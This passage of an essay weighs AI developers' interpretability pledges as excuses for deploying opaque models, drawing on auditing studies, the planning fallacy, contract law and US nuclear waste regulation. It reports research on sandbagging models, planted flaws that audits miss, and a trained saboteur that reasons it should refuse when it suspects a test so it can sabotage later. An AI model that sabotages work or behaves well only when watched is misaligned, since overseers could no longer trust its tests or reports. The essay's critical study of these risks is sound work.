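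How well a tool detects a planted flaw can depend on how the flaw was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values, identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers trained a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk, and to 10.8% when they worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. The type of flaw also matters. In *How to train your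 model organism* (2026), which covers models with planted biases in medical advice, interpretability tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but one of them made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for surprising behaviour, rather than planting flaws, and looked for its cause by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. They then asked AI agents to predict, for many such cases, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three interpretability tools that had worked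 well in auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted flaw often shows up as something out of place, such as a concept that appears inside the model but nowhere in the conversation. In the natural cases, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools typically reported both the cause and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other. They reported the connection explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

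That result has limits. The agents could read the models' internal values but not change them, and the researchers tested only tools that read such values. Anyone who wanted the answer could also have made the edit. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure here is still a bad sign for harder questions that nobody can check that way. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the company has this evidence from its own staff.

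Natural flaws might sometimes be easier to find than planted ones. The red team in the sandbagging game trained underperformance directly into its models. A model that decided for itself to underperform would have to reason about when to do so, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that this reasoning could give it away. Even so, it is safest to assume that a detection rate measured on one kind of planted flaw may be far from the rate on real ones, and is more likely too high than too low.

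### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose proper testing shows that a scan catches 80% of serious flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If 2% of models have a serious flaw, then out of 10,000 models, 200 are flawed and 9,800 are sound.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

About 25% of flagged models are flawed (160 of 650), compared with about 0.4% of cleared models (40 of 9,350).

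A developer with this scan could fairly announce that it detects most serious problems. But to decide whether to release a model that has passed, the developer needs the chance that the model still has the flaw, about 0.4% or one in 230, rather than the 80% detection rate. The developer also needs some idea of how bad the flaw would be. That chance may be acceptable if the flaw is a tendency to flatter, but it would be alarming if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe, particularly since the same model may serve millions of people at once.

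The developer needs the 25% figure to decide what to do about a model that has failed the test. Three alarms in four are false, so staff under pressure to ship may get used to explaining alarms away. But a flagged model is about twelve times as likely to be flawed as one that nobody has scanned, which is surely reason enough to stop and investigate.

Both figures assume that 2% of models are flawed, but nobody knows the real share. If it were 20%, about 80% of the models flagged by the same scan would be flawed, but so would 5% of those it cleared. A developer therefore can't work out how safe a cleared model is from the scan's error rates alone.

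How often the developer uses the scan also matters. Amodei recommends in a footnote that companies treat interpretability like a hidden exam. They should be very hesitant to train a model on the results, and should not consult them too many times while adjusting it, because the model may pass without being any better. Suppose that each round of adjustment leaves the flaw in place but gives the scan an independent 20% chance of missing it. The chance that the flawed model passes at least once in three rounds is about 49% (1 − 0.8³).

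### The case for testing alone

Perhaps nobody needs a promise of understanding. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine rightly relies on treatments nobody can explain, so long as trials show that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the subject, found no consensus, and identified London as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first. Even an opponent, in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, calls London's argument the best objection to the view that doctors should avoid opaque AI.

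London holds that ignorance is common, and also that results from rigorous trials are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. A doctor who insists on a system she can explain, when a more accurate one is available, will misdiagnose patients whom the more accurate one would have helped.

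If this holds for language models, the promissory excuse loses its first premise, the duty to understand. The auditing research gives this view some support. The best tools in *AuditBench* were behavioural, and in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the agents that saw only the conversation did as well as any other.

Critics answer that results from tests of AI don't carry over to new settings as well as results from drug trials. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. It outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. They reply that better data and more open development would reveal such weaknesses, and that a system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. This seems right for a tool with one job, because somebody can test it in the hospital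 where doctors will use it. Such testing is much harder for a model that people use for almost anything. London would restrict a system to the tasks for which testers have validated it, and a developer who appeals to him should accept the same restriction.

A more serious difference is that lithium cannot tell whether the patient is in a trial, while the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026. A test conversation from Treutlein and colleagues illustrates what this could lead to. An employee pressed one of their saboteur models to release another model outside the company without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur questioned whether the situation was real and wrote that, if it was a test, refusing might win it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, which would have looked like good behaviour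 to anyone who saw only the refusal. Because the researchers had trained this model to be a saboteur, the case shows that such reasoning is possible, but not that it is common.

Good test results are harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of research sabotage. This is reassuring, but a model that sabotages research only when it is sure nobody is testing it could have produced the same result.

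Defenders of testing still have good replies. Patients in drug trials also behave differently when they know doctors are watching, and researchers deal with this by not telling them which treatment they received and by following up after approval, without waiting for a theory of the mechanism. Developers can also build tests out of real work and keep monitoring models after release. Sometimes they can even remove a problem that they can neither explain nor reliably detect. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance, although this may not work for open-ended tasks that have no perfect answer. Interpretability tools also need testing before anyone should believe their results. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses such tools to check whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it, and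 that the company hedges its findings because nobody can verify them.

I think these replies defeat the claim that nobody may deploy a model they cannot explain, but they do not restore full confidence in good behaviour during tests. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so a developer needs some evidence that the model could not produce that way, and interpretability is a leading candidate for supplying it. The developer should therefore promise a demonstrated ability to detect dangerous flaws, including ones that a model hides, rather than general understanding. A developer who thinks its tests already provide this ability should say so and defend the release without relying on a promise.

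### The minimum terms

Amodei did not need to set out contract terms in his essay, but a developer who offers such a goal as an excuse has to add them. The right-hand column below gives an invented example.

| Term | In the April 2025 essay | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" | Auditors with interpretability tools identify at least 80% of serious planted flaws and flag at most 5% of sound models |
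| Date | "By 2027" | 31 December 2027 |
| Measure | None | 100 flawed and 100 sound versions of the newest model, with flaws planted in several different ways |
| Judge | None | An outside body that plants the flaws, keeps them secret and publishes the score |
| Resources | "Doubling down", and investment in start-ups | A published minimum of staff and computing power for each year |
| Failure | None | The developer withdraws the model from general sale within 90 days |

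The measure has to include a comparison with auditors who see only the model's outputs. Otherwise, a developer could credit interpretability with discoveries that ordinary testing would have made. It should also include some naturally occurring behaviour, given how differently the tools performed on it. The sample has to be large enough to give a reliable result. If a scan raises no false alarms on five sound models, its true false-alarm rate could still easily be 30%. It would have to clear about 59 sound models in a row to give 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%.

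An outside judge matters because the developer has a stake in the result and can influence it in many ways that look harmless, such as by choosing the flaws. In the January 2026 game, Anthropic's staff trained the saboteurs and one of their colleagues looked for them. That was reasonable for research, and they were open about its limits, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the company had kept its promise. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game at least had a referee and a standard for winning that the players knew beforehand.

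The pledge should specify resources because, if the research fails, a record of what the developer spent is some of the best evidence that it really tried.

If the research fails, the developer could withdraw the model, restrict it to uses that the tests cover well, or put off training a larger one. It has to name the activity and the date in advance, when it does not yet know how much it will lose by stopping. If the promise left these out, the people who bear the risk would be no better protected after the deadline than before it.

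## Telling honest delay from bad faith

Suppose a developer pledges a specific result by a specific date, misses the date, then sets a new one and keeps selling the model. This is a deferral, which means moving, weakening or dropping a pledged date or result while continuing the conduct that the pledge excused. Outsiders can see the deferral but not the reason for it, and how much the developer is to blame depends heavily on that reason.

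### Four explanations of a missed date

A developer may miss its date because of bad luck. A well-funded team can spend two years on the most promising method before finding that it does not work. That excuses the delay, but not necessarily a decision to keep deploying the model afterwards.

A developer plans negligently if it means what it says but picks the date carelessly. Perhaps it never checked how long similar research had taken, or assumed that every experiment would work the first time. It has not lied, but other people relied on a date it had no good reason to give. Its fault is like that of Jones in Sliwa's example, who never read the label on the poison. The easier it would have been to check, the more blame the developer deserves.

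Self-deception is worse than negligence, because a self-deceived developer avoids evidence that a negligent one only fails to collect. Its managers might stop asking the research team for forecasts once the forecasts become discouraging. They may believe the pledge when they repeat it, but they are still in bad faith, since they believe it only because they have avoided evidence against it.

An insincere developer does not intend to keep the pledge, or has quietly abandoned it but still cites it. It deserves the most blame because it deceives people to stop them objecting to a risk. An unlucky developer had an excuse until the date passed, but a developer that was insincere from the start never had one, because it never sincerely committed to finding anything out.

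### How often sincere people are late

Sincere people often miss their own deadlines. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called it the "planning fallacy" when people are confident that their own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested how common this is in everyday work.

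In the first of their five studies, they telephoned 37 students at a Canadian university who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also said when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half met even that date.

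The students seem to have believed their forecasts. In the second study, students were on average 74% certain of finishing a piece of academic work by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others, so the students were probably not just trying to look good.

In the third study, students thought aloud while making a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about problems they had met in the past. They blamed their own past lateness on causes that were more temporary and more specific to the task than those they gave for a friend's lateness. A developer that blames each delay on a one-off problem may therefore be sincere, even as the list of such problems grows.

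Reminding people of their record did not help much. In the fourth study, students who had just recalled that they usually finished about a day before a deadline were still too optimistic about a new assignment. The bias disappeared only among students who also worked out when they would finish if they kept to that habit, and described how that might happen. Sixty per cent of these students finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those who had no reminder. But their forecasts were no more accurate on average, because more of them were too pessimistic.

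Outsiders, by contrast, expected too much delay. In the last study, observers read about individual students from the fourth study and predicted when they would finish. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's record, but hardly any of the students had. Similarly, a developer's critics are more likely than its managers to look at past delays, but they may give those delays too much weight.

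A thesis differs from interpretability research in that students know a thesis can be finished. Companies also plan in groups, and the British Psychological Society reports a 2005 experiment in which people who made estimates together thought more about their strengths and so became more optimistic. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, which explains the bias by the pleasure of expecting a task to be easy, paying people for accurate forecasts reduces the bias and paying them for speed increases it. A developer racing its rivals has strong reasons to care about speed.

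These findings make insincerity a less likely explanation of a missed date, but the developer may still have been negligent. Psychologists have known about the planning fallacy since 1979, and a company that manages large projects ought to allow for it. The students also gained little by naming an early date, whereas a developer that wants people to tolerate an opaque model has a motive to name one. Buehler and colleagues note a similar motive in promoters of large public projects, who may deliberately give optimistic estimates to win approval.

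### Does planning to do good later loosen conduct now?

Even a sincere pledge could do harm if people who plan to do good later allow themselves to behave worse in the meantime. In psychology, moral licensing is the idea that good behaviour makes later bad behaviour more likely. In four studies, Cascio and Plant found that merely expecting to do good had the same effect (*Prospective moral licensing*, 2015).

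Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes a study in which researchers asked some undergraduates whether they would give blood at a drive in the next few weeks. On a questionnaire afterward, the 25 who said yes expressed more prejudice against black people than 29 students who had answered an unrelated question and 27 who had answered neither. The groups were small, and the 25 had selected themselves by saying yes, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

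Research on licensing in general has not held up well. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined earlier studies and estimated an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. It also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated randomly chosen studies from the literature online, with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing, but only 8% of the replications did. Another 72% of the replications showed no effect, and 20% showed the opposite effect, in which people who had done good went on to do more of it.

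Moral licensing may still be a real effect in some settings. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, analysed 115 experiments and corrected for publication bias. They found an effect of about half a standard deviation when other people were watching the participants and none when nobody was, which could explain why so many online replications failed. On good deeds that people have only planned, the dissertation *What I achieved versus what I will achieve* reports that, in two of three experiments, thinking about past accomplishments led to harsher judgments of a female job applicant than thinking about future ones.

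Developers make their pledges in public, so the result for observed behaviour is the relevant one. But these experiments tested individuals making small choices, which is weak evidence about how a company makes decisions about safety. Outsiders should look at what a developer does after making a pledge, rather than treat the pledge itself as evidence that the developer has become careless.

### How much trust a missed date should cost

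An invented example shows how much a missed date should affect an outsider's trust. Suppose the outsider is initially 80% confident that a developer is acting in good faith, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that a sincere developer misses any given date half the time, while an insincere one misses it 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the outsider should multiply the odds by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, after each miss. The first miss lowers the odds to about 2.1 to 1, or 68% confidence. A second lowers confidence to 53%, and a third to 37%.

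Bad faith therefore becomes the more likely explanation only after three misses, and even this may be too harsh on the developer. If sincere developers were late as often as the thesis students, who missed about 70% of their dates, confidence in the developer's sincerity would still be 62% after three misses. The calculation also treats each miss as independent evidence, but one obstacle can cause several delays. If a sincere developer that had missed one date had an 80% chance of missing each of the next two, confidence would end at 60%. However, a sincere developer that knew about the obstacle ought to have allowed for it when setting its next date.

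A developer's response to a missed deadline can be better evidence of good or bad faith than the missed deadline itself. Suppose a sincere developer promptly discloses a missed deadline 60% of the time and an insincere one does so 20% of the time. Prompt disclosure is then three times as likely from a sincere developer, and failure to disclose promptly is twice as likely from an insincere one (80% against 40%).

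| Dates missed | Confidence from the misses alone | If the developer promptly discloses each miss | If it stays silent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 68% | 86% | 51% |
| 2 | 53% | 91% | 22% |
| 3 | 37% | 94% | 7% |

Although the two developers have the same record of results, after three misses the outsider should be almost sure that the one who disclosed the misses is in good faith and that the silent one is not.

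Insincere developers can easily admit delays too, and they will once they learn that doing so wins trust. If sincere developers were only 1.2 times as likely as insincere ones to disclose a miss, confidence in a developer's sincerity would be about 50% after three disclosed misses. With the figures above, sincere developers must be at least 1.9 times as likely to disclose a miss for the disclosure to cancel the effect of the miss.

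Outsiders should therefore give most weight to disclosures that an insincere developer would be reluctant to make. Such a developer could easily announce, after the date has passed, that the work is taking longer than hoped. It would be less willing to warn people six months before the date, when customers can still change their plans, or to publish the research team's own estimate of its chances. A developer can also publish the original wording of its pledge alongside the result and let an outside researcher check the comparison. Even then, it might disclose a small delay to draw attention away from a large one.

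### What contract law can suggest

Courts have long had to decide whether someone who broke a promise was dishonest or merely failed to keep it. Their rules suggest what outsiders might look for when a developer has not kept a pledge. The rules do not govern such pledges, since a public statement of aims is not ordinarily a contract.

American courts take a promise to imply that the promisor intends to perform, so a person who promises without that intention can be liable for promissory fraud. In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, Ayres and Klass (2006) draft rules based on their book *Insincere Promises*. Under these rules, breaking a promise never proves by itself that the promisor was insincere when making it, because people change their minds. Better evidence of insincerity is that the promisor made no preparations, knew at the time that they could not perform, broke similar promises without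 explanation, or gave up soon after repeating the promise although nothing had changed. Partial performance often indicates sincerity, but some promisors take a few small steps only to put off a lawsuit.

Ayres and Klass's degrees of fault correspond closely to the four explanations. A promisor commits fraud by misstating an intention knowingly or recklessly, which would cover many cases of self-deception. Someone who honestly intends to perform but carelessly overstates the chance of success would face a lesser claim for negligent misrepresentation, which they want courts to recognise. A promisor who was merely unlucky misrepresented nothing. Without evidence to the contrary, Ayres and Klass would take a statement of intention to mean that performance is at least 50% likely. By that standard, a developer that promised a result while privately putting its chances at 30% would mislead people,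 even if it meant to do its best.

Ayres and Klass also consider promisors who intend to perform only under certain conditions, and are more tolerant of those who would give up if costs rose than of those who would give up if a better offer came along. By that standard, a developer that would cut its interpretability team only in a financial crisis is more sincere than one that would move the team to a profitable new product at the first opportunity. Ayres and Klass add that an agent can be honestly mistaken about what the company intends. A chief scientist may sincerely announce a date without knowing that the finance department plans to halve the team, so outsiders need to judge the company by its decisions as well as its spokesman's sincerity.

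Promissory fraud concerns the promisor's state of mind when making the promise, while the duty of good faith governs conduct afterwards. Under section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, every party to a contract owes this duty. According to the commentary, as Miller Law quotes it, a party can violate the duty "even though the actor believes his conduct to be justified", and bad faith "may consist of inaction". Mondaq's *Litigating the Implied Covenant of Good Faith* also lists lack of diligence among section 205's examples of bad faith.

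Feinman, in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, discusses a New Jersey case in which a racquet club gave notice that it was using an option in its lease but failed to send the required payment. The landlord and its lawyer responded with evasions designed to defeat the option. The court held that the landlord had violated the duty of good faith even though it had complied with every express term. A developer could similarly publish every progress report it promised while avoiding the one question readers needed it to answer.

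Courts disagree about how far the duty extends. The New Jersey court also required proof of a bad motive. Feinman considers this a mistake, because the duty includes reasonable standards of fair dealing that a party can breach without meaning to. In another case he discusses, a federal court rejected a Burger King franchisee's claim that the company had wrongly allowed a competing restaurant nearby, because no express term forbade it. A developer that offers its pledge as an excuse is asking people to tolerate a risk because of what they reasonably take the pledge to mean. It should be held to that meaning, though it might argue, as narrowly as the federal court did, that it owes people only what the pledge literally states.

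Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which applies to sales of goods, lets a party act on its doubts before the other side fails to perform. Under New York's version, *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance* (New York State Senate, 2014), a party with reasonable grounds for doubt may make a written demand for adequate assurance. It may suspend its own performance until the assurance comes, if that is commercially reasonable. If none comes within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the other side has repudiated the contract. A buyer who accepted an earlier faulty delivery can still demand assurance.

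This procedure is useful because nobody has to work out what the promisor is thinking. An outsider who doubts a research pledge could ask the developer for its current staffing, latest results and own forecast, and set a date for the answer. People who accepted the first delay could still ask after the second. But unlike a buyer, who can withhold payment, a person whose loan application goes through an opaque model has nothing to withhold. Large customers and regulators are in a better position to insist on an answer.

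### Five signs, and their innocent readings

The arithmetic and the legal tests suggest five things for an outsider to examine. None of them proves bad faith, because each could have an innocent explanation.

Spending on interpretability should be judged against the size of the task. If a developer doubles its interpretability team from 20 people to 40 while spending ten times as much on training larger models, it can truthfully report that the team has grown, even though the team may be falling behind. The developer may still be acting in good faith, since trained researchers are scarce and extra staff do not always speed up difficult research. An outsider could ask whether the team had requested people or computing power and been refused.

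**Disclosure of delays.** Silence about a delay counts against a developer, especially if the research team had known about the delay for months. But the managers may not have known, or may have been waiting for one last experiment that could have put the work back on schedule. Internal forecasts would help to settle this. Managers who were warned and kept quoting the old date have no such explanation. Those who made sure that no warning reached them were deceiving themselves.

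**A developer can change its target but keep the target's name.** For example, it might pledge to detect most serious problems in its newest model, then announce that it has met its "interpretability goal" by detecting most planted flaws in a small one. People who remember only the goal's name will think it has kept its word. But researchers sometimes have good reason to change a target. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that had done well on planted flaws did not help with natural behaviour, which would justify replacing a test based only on planted flaws. Defenders of revisable policies can fairly cite cases like this. An honest developer would announce the change before it knew the score on the new test, and would keep reporting the score on the old one.

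**Growing exposure.** A million people might use a model when its developer promises results within two years. Two years later, a hundred million people use its successor and the results are still two years away. The new delay exposes a hundred times as many people to the risk. The growth may only mean that the product is useful, and better testing may have reduced the risk to each user. In that case, the developer should be able to show that the total risk is still tolerable without relying on an assessment it made for the smaller group.

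**Who bears the cost of delay.** Ayres and Klass regard a promisor's belief that keeping the promise was in their own best interest as strong evidence that they intended to keep it. If a developer keeps earning money from an opaque model however late the research is, it has little financial reason to finish. But this is normal for a company doing research, and managers can care about the work for other reasons. A sincere developer could still choose to bear some of the cost of delay, for instance by agreeing to narrow the model's release for as long as the work is late. An outside deadline might also speed up the work. In Buehler and colleagues' second study, 81% of students who had a deadline from somebody else met it, although only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

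An outsider who finds several signs of bad faith should be careful about adding them up, because they may share a cause. If each sign were twice as likely from an insincere developer as from a sincere one, and all five were independent, finding all of them would turn odds of 4 to 1 in favour of good faith into 8 to 1 against. But a sudden shortage of money, for example, could lead a sincere developer to cut the team, say little about it and sell more widely. If one cause explained all five signs, they might deserve little more weight than one.

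### Can the excuse expire while good faith remains?

A developer might show none of these signs of bad faith. It might fund the research generously, report every delay early and keep its target fixed, but still be unable to explain its models after missing three dates. Saying that its excuse has run out may seem harsh, especially if we resent people for a lack of regard, as Strawson held. This developer has shown plenty of regard.

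Good faith alone never excused a developer for deploying a model it didn't understand. Its promise to understand the model covered the risk only until the stated date. Suppose a hospital lets a trainee surgeon operate while she prepares for a qualifying examination. She studies hard, fails three times and reports each result at once. Nobody would call her dishonest or blame her for failing, but she would be wrong to keep operating just because she still sincerely hoped to pass. Similarly, a developer that misses its date through no fault of its own can still be to blame for deploying the model as if it had met it.

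The earlier figures can also illustrate the difference between trusting a developer and expecting it to succeed. Suppose everyone accepts that the developer is sincere and doubts only whether current methods can solve the research problem. An outsider starts 80% confident that they can. If they can, the research has a 50% chance of success in each period, and if they can't, the chance is 5%. Three failures reduce the outsider's confidence in the methods from 80% to 37%, and the chance of success in the next period falls from 41% to 22%. Prompt disclosure can raise confidence in the developer's honesty to 94%, but it does not make the research more likely to succeed.

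If an excuse ends on its date, some developers will probably name distant dates or none at all. But a developer that names a distant date is asking people to accept a longer period of risk, which is harder to justify from the start, and one that names no date has given nobody a reason to wait. Under section 205, good faith requires reasonable conduct as well as honesty, so a developer that continues against such poor odds might stop acting in good faith when its excuse expires. Critics should still separate the charge of dishonesty from the charge that the excuse has expired. If they accuse an honest developer of lying, it can answer by proving its honesty, and never has to explain why it is still deploying the model.

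## Nuclear waste and drug approval: permission granted on a promised answer

US regulators have allowed two risky activities on the promise that someone would supply a missing answer later. Nuclear plants produced waste that nobody yet had a way to dispose of permanently, and drug companies sold medicines before a trial had confirmed that patients benefited. Both arrangements have lasted more than thirty years, long enough to compare what was promised with what happened.

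### Reactors with nowhere to send their waste

A reactor uses its fuel rods for four to six years. The rods come out hot and emit enough radiation to kill a person nearby within minutes, so operators keep them in deep pools of water at the plant. Most early plants had little room in their pools because their designers expected to ship the fuel away once it had cooled, either for burial or for reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium. But President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and no burial site existed.

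The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop granting reactors operating licences until it had determined that their waste could be disposed of without undue risk. The Commission refused in July 1977. It said it had "reasonable confidence" that a safe method would be available in due course, and that it would not go on licensing reactors otherwise.

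The owners of two nuclear plants soon asked to pack fuel more closely in their storage pools, which were running out of space. Without the change, Vermont Yankee would have to shut down in August 1978 and Prairie Island, in Minnesota, by the spring of 1979. Closer packing would raise Vermont Yankee's capacity from 600 fuel assemblies to 2,000 and Prairie Island's from 198 to 687. A New England environmental coalition and Minnesota's pollution agency objected that the plants might become permanent waste stores. In response, the Commission's appeal board cited the 1977 statement and presumed that a repository (a permanent burial site deep underground) would exist when needed.

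In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Leventhal (1979) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the Commission had never examined this assurance in a proceeding devoted to the question. The court asked the Commission to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–09, when the two plants' licences would expire, and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. The court left the new permissions in force because cancelling them would effectively have shut the plants. The Commission said in a letter about the ruling that the court had not intended to halt licensing.

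The ruling set a deadline for the promise and made the Commission consider what would happen if it was missed. It did not include a stop clause, a statement of which activity would end if no solution came in time.

### A date that kept moving

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered the court in August 1984, in the first decision collected in *NRC Waste Confidence Positions*. It found reasonable assurance that deep burial was technically feasible and that a repository would open by 2007–09, the years the court had taken from the licences' expiry dates. It also found that fuel could stay safely at a plant for at least 30 years after the plant's licence expired. The Commission admitted that its decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years. Much of its confidence came from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, in which Congress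 had set a schedule for building a repository and established a way to pay for it.

By 1990 the Department of Energy, which had to build the repository, had delayed its target to 2010. The Commission moved its date to the first quarter of the twenty-first century. Yucca Mountain in Nevada was by then the only site under study, and the Commission reasoned that if the site proved unsuitable by about 2000, the department would still have 25 years to develop another. A commenter from the campaign group Public Citizen thought it more prudent to assume that four sites would fail, and saw no basis for expecting a repository before 2055.

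The Commission also lengthened the interval between reviews from five years to ten, because it thought naming a single year so far ahead would suggest a precision nobody had. That was a fair point about forecasting, but the longer interval also meant the Commission would have to admit a delay less often.

In 2010 the Commission stopped giving a date for a repository and found only that one would be available "when necessary". The Department of Energy had abandoned Yucca Mountain after twenty years of work and had no other site in mind. The Commission also doubled the period for which it considered storage at the plants safe.

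| Decision | When the repository was due | How far off that was | Storage after the licence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–09 | 23 to 25 years | Safe for at least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | Up to 35 years | Safe for at least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No figure | Safe for at least 60 years |
| 2014 | No date in the rule; the Department of Energy forecast 2048 | 34 years | Effects studied for 60 years, 160 years and indefinitely |

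In 2014 the repository was further off than it had been in 1984. No single decision looks outrageous, and the Commission publicly explained each one. But reactors kept running and producing waste, and the Commission revised its forecast long before the old date arrived, so there was never a year when the country had to treat the promise as broken.

### What happens if there is never a repository

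Four states, an Indian community living beside Prairie Island and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision, and the same appeals court struck it down. The court did so because the Commission had never studied what would happen if no repository was built, not because the date was missing. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Sentelle (2012) shared the challengers' doubts that a repository would ever be built, but said the court did not need to settle the matter.

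Federal environmental law requires an agency to consider how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The agency can skip considering the severity only if the chance of harm is "remote and speculative", and Sentelle thought a "reasonable assurance" of success fell far short of showing that. He wrote that the Commission apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

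Sentelle took a similar view of the pools. The Commission had argued that past leaks had done negligible harm to health and that its inspectors would prevent further trouble. He replied that past leaks might have been harmless only by luck, and that the Commission could not support a scientific finding about the next sixty years by pointing to its own oversight. A developer who says that its opaque models have caused no disaster so far, and that its staff are watching them, makes much the same argument.

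In response to the ruling, the Commission announced in August 2012 that it would issue no licence that depended on the rejected rule until it had dealt with the court's objections, though it kept processing applications. The suspension lasted about two years. In 1979 the court had only asked for a better-supported promise, and licensing had continued.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) replaced the findings with a study of what would happen if a repository opened within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life, within 160 years, or never. The Commission concluded that most of the environmental effects would be small even if no repository ever opened. It assumed that institutions would keep regulating the waste and that somebody would replace the storage casks about once a century. It left the timing of a repository out of the rule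 and set no schedule for another review. It then lifted the suspension (*NRC Approves Final Rule on Spent Fuel Storage*, 2014), and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in 2016.

The Commission had in effect changed its defence. Until 2012 it licensed reactors on the grounds that a solution was coming. Since 2014 it has licensed them because it considers the wait tolerable however long it lasts, so its justification no longer depends on a promised repository. I find this more candid than saying a repository would be available "when necessary", but the change also removed the last regular occasion for asking when the repository would open. The new position still assumes that people not yet born will replace the casks every hundred years, which is a promise made on their behalf.

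### The price of missing 1998

The Department of Energy had also made a promise that courts could enforce. In contracts dating from 1983, it agreed to start taking spent fuel from the plants by 31 January 1998 in return for fees from their owners. A federal court held in 2000 that the department had broken the contracts, and it still has not taken any of the fuel.

The owners have been suing for their storage costs ever since. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024), a law firm's account of a government audit, the department had paid about $11.1 billion by 2024 and could expect to owe another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion, up from an estimate of $34.1 billion to $41 billion a year earlier.

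One of the claimants owns Vermont Yankee, the plant that ran short of pool space in the 1970s. *Vermont Yankee* (2024), a ruling in the third round of the owner's litigation, addressed a claim of $191.5 million for 2014 to 2018, of which the government disputed only about $55.6 million. During those years the plant shut down for good and its remaining fuel went into dry storage on the site, as objectors had warned in the 1970s. Another company, Connecticut Yankee, asked for a sixth round of damages in April 2026 (Lotshaw, 2026, *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays*).

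The damages are large, but they put little financial pressure on the department because the Treasury pays them from a general fund for legal claims, not from the department's own budget. The money goes to the plants' owners, and people who live near the stored fuel receive none of it, although they bear the risk.

Lack of money does not explain the delay either. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* reports that commercial plants paid $21.8 billion into the fund between 1983 and September 2025, and that interest and other gains added $37.3 billion. In 2013 the appeals court in Washington ordered the department to propose cutting the fee to zero, because the department had no disposal plan on which to base a charge. The plants' owners stopped paying when collection ended in 2014, but this did not produce a repository.

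### California's opposite order

A 1976 California law forbids the state's energy commission to approve a new nuclear plant until the commission finds that a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The Natural Resources Defense Council's petition asked for something similar nationwide. The California law is a conditional commitment, which rules out a further step until a stated result is achieved. Some people want AI developers to accept such a commitment before they train larger models.

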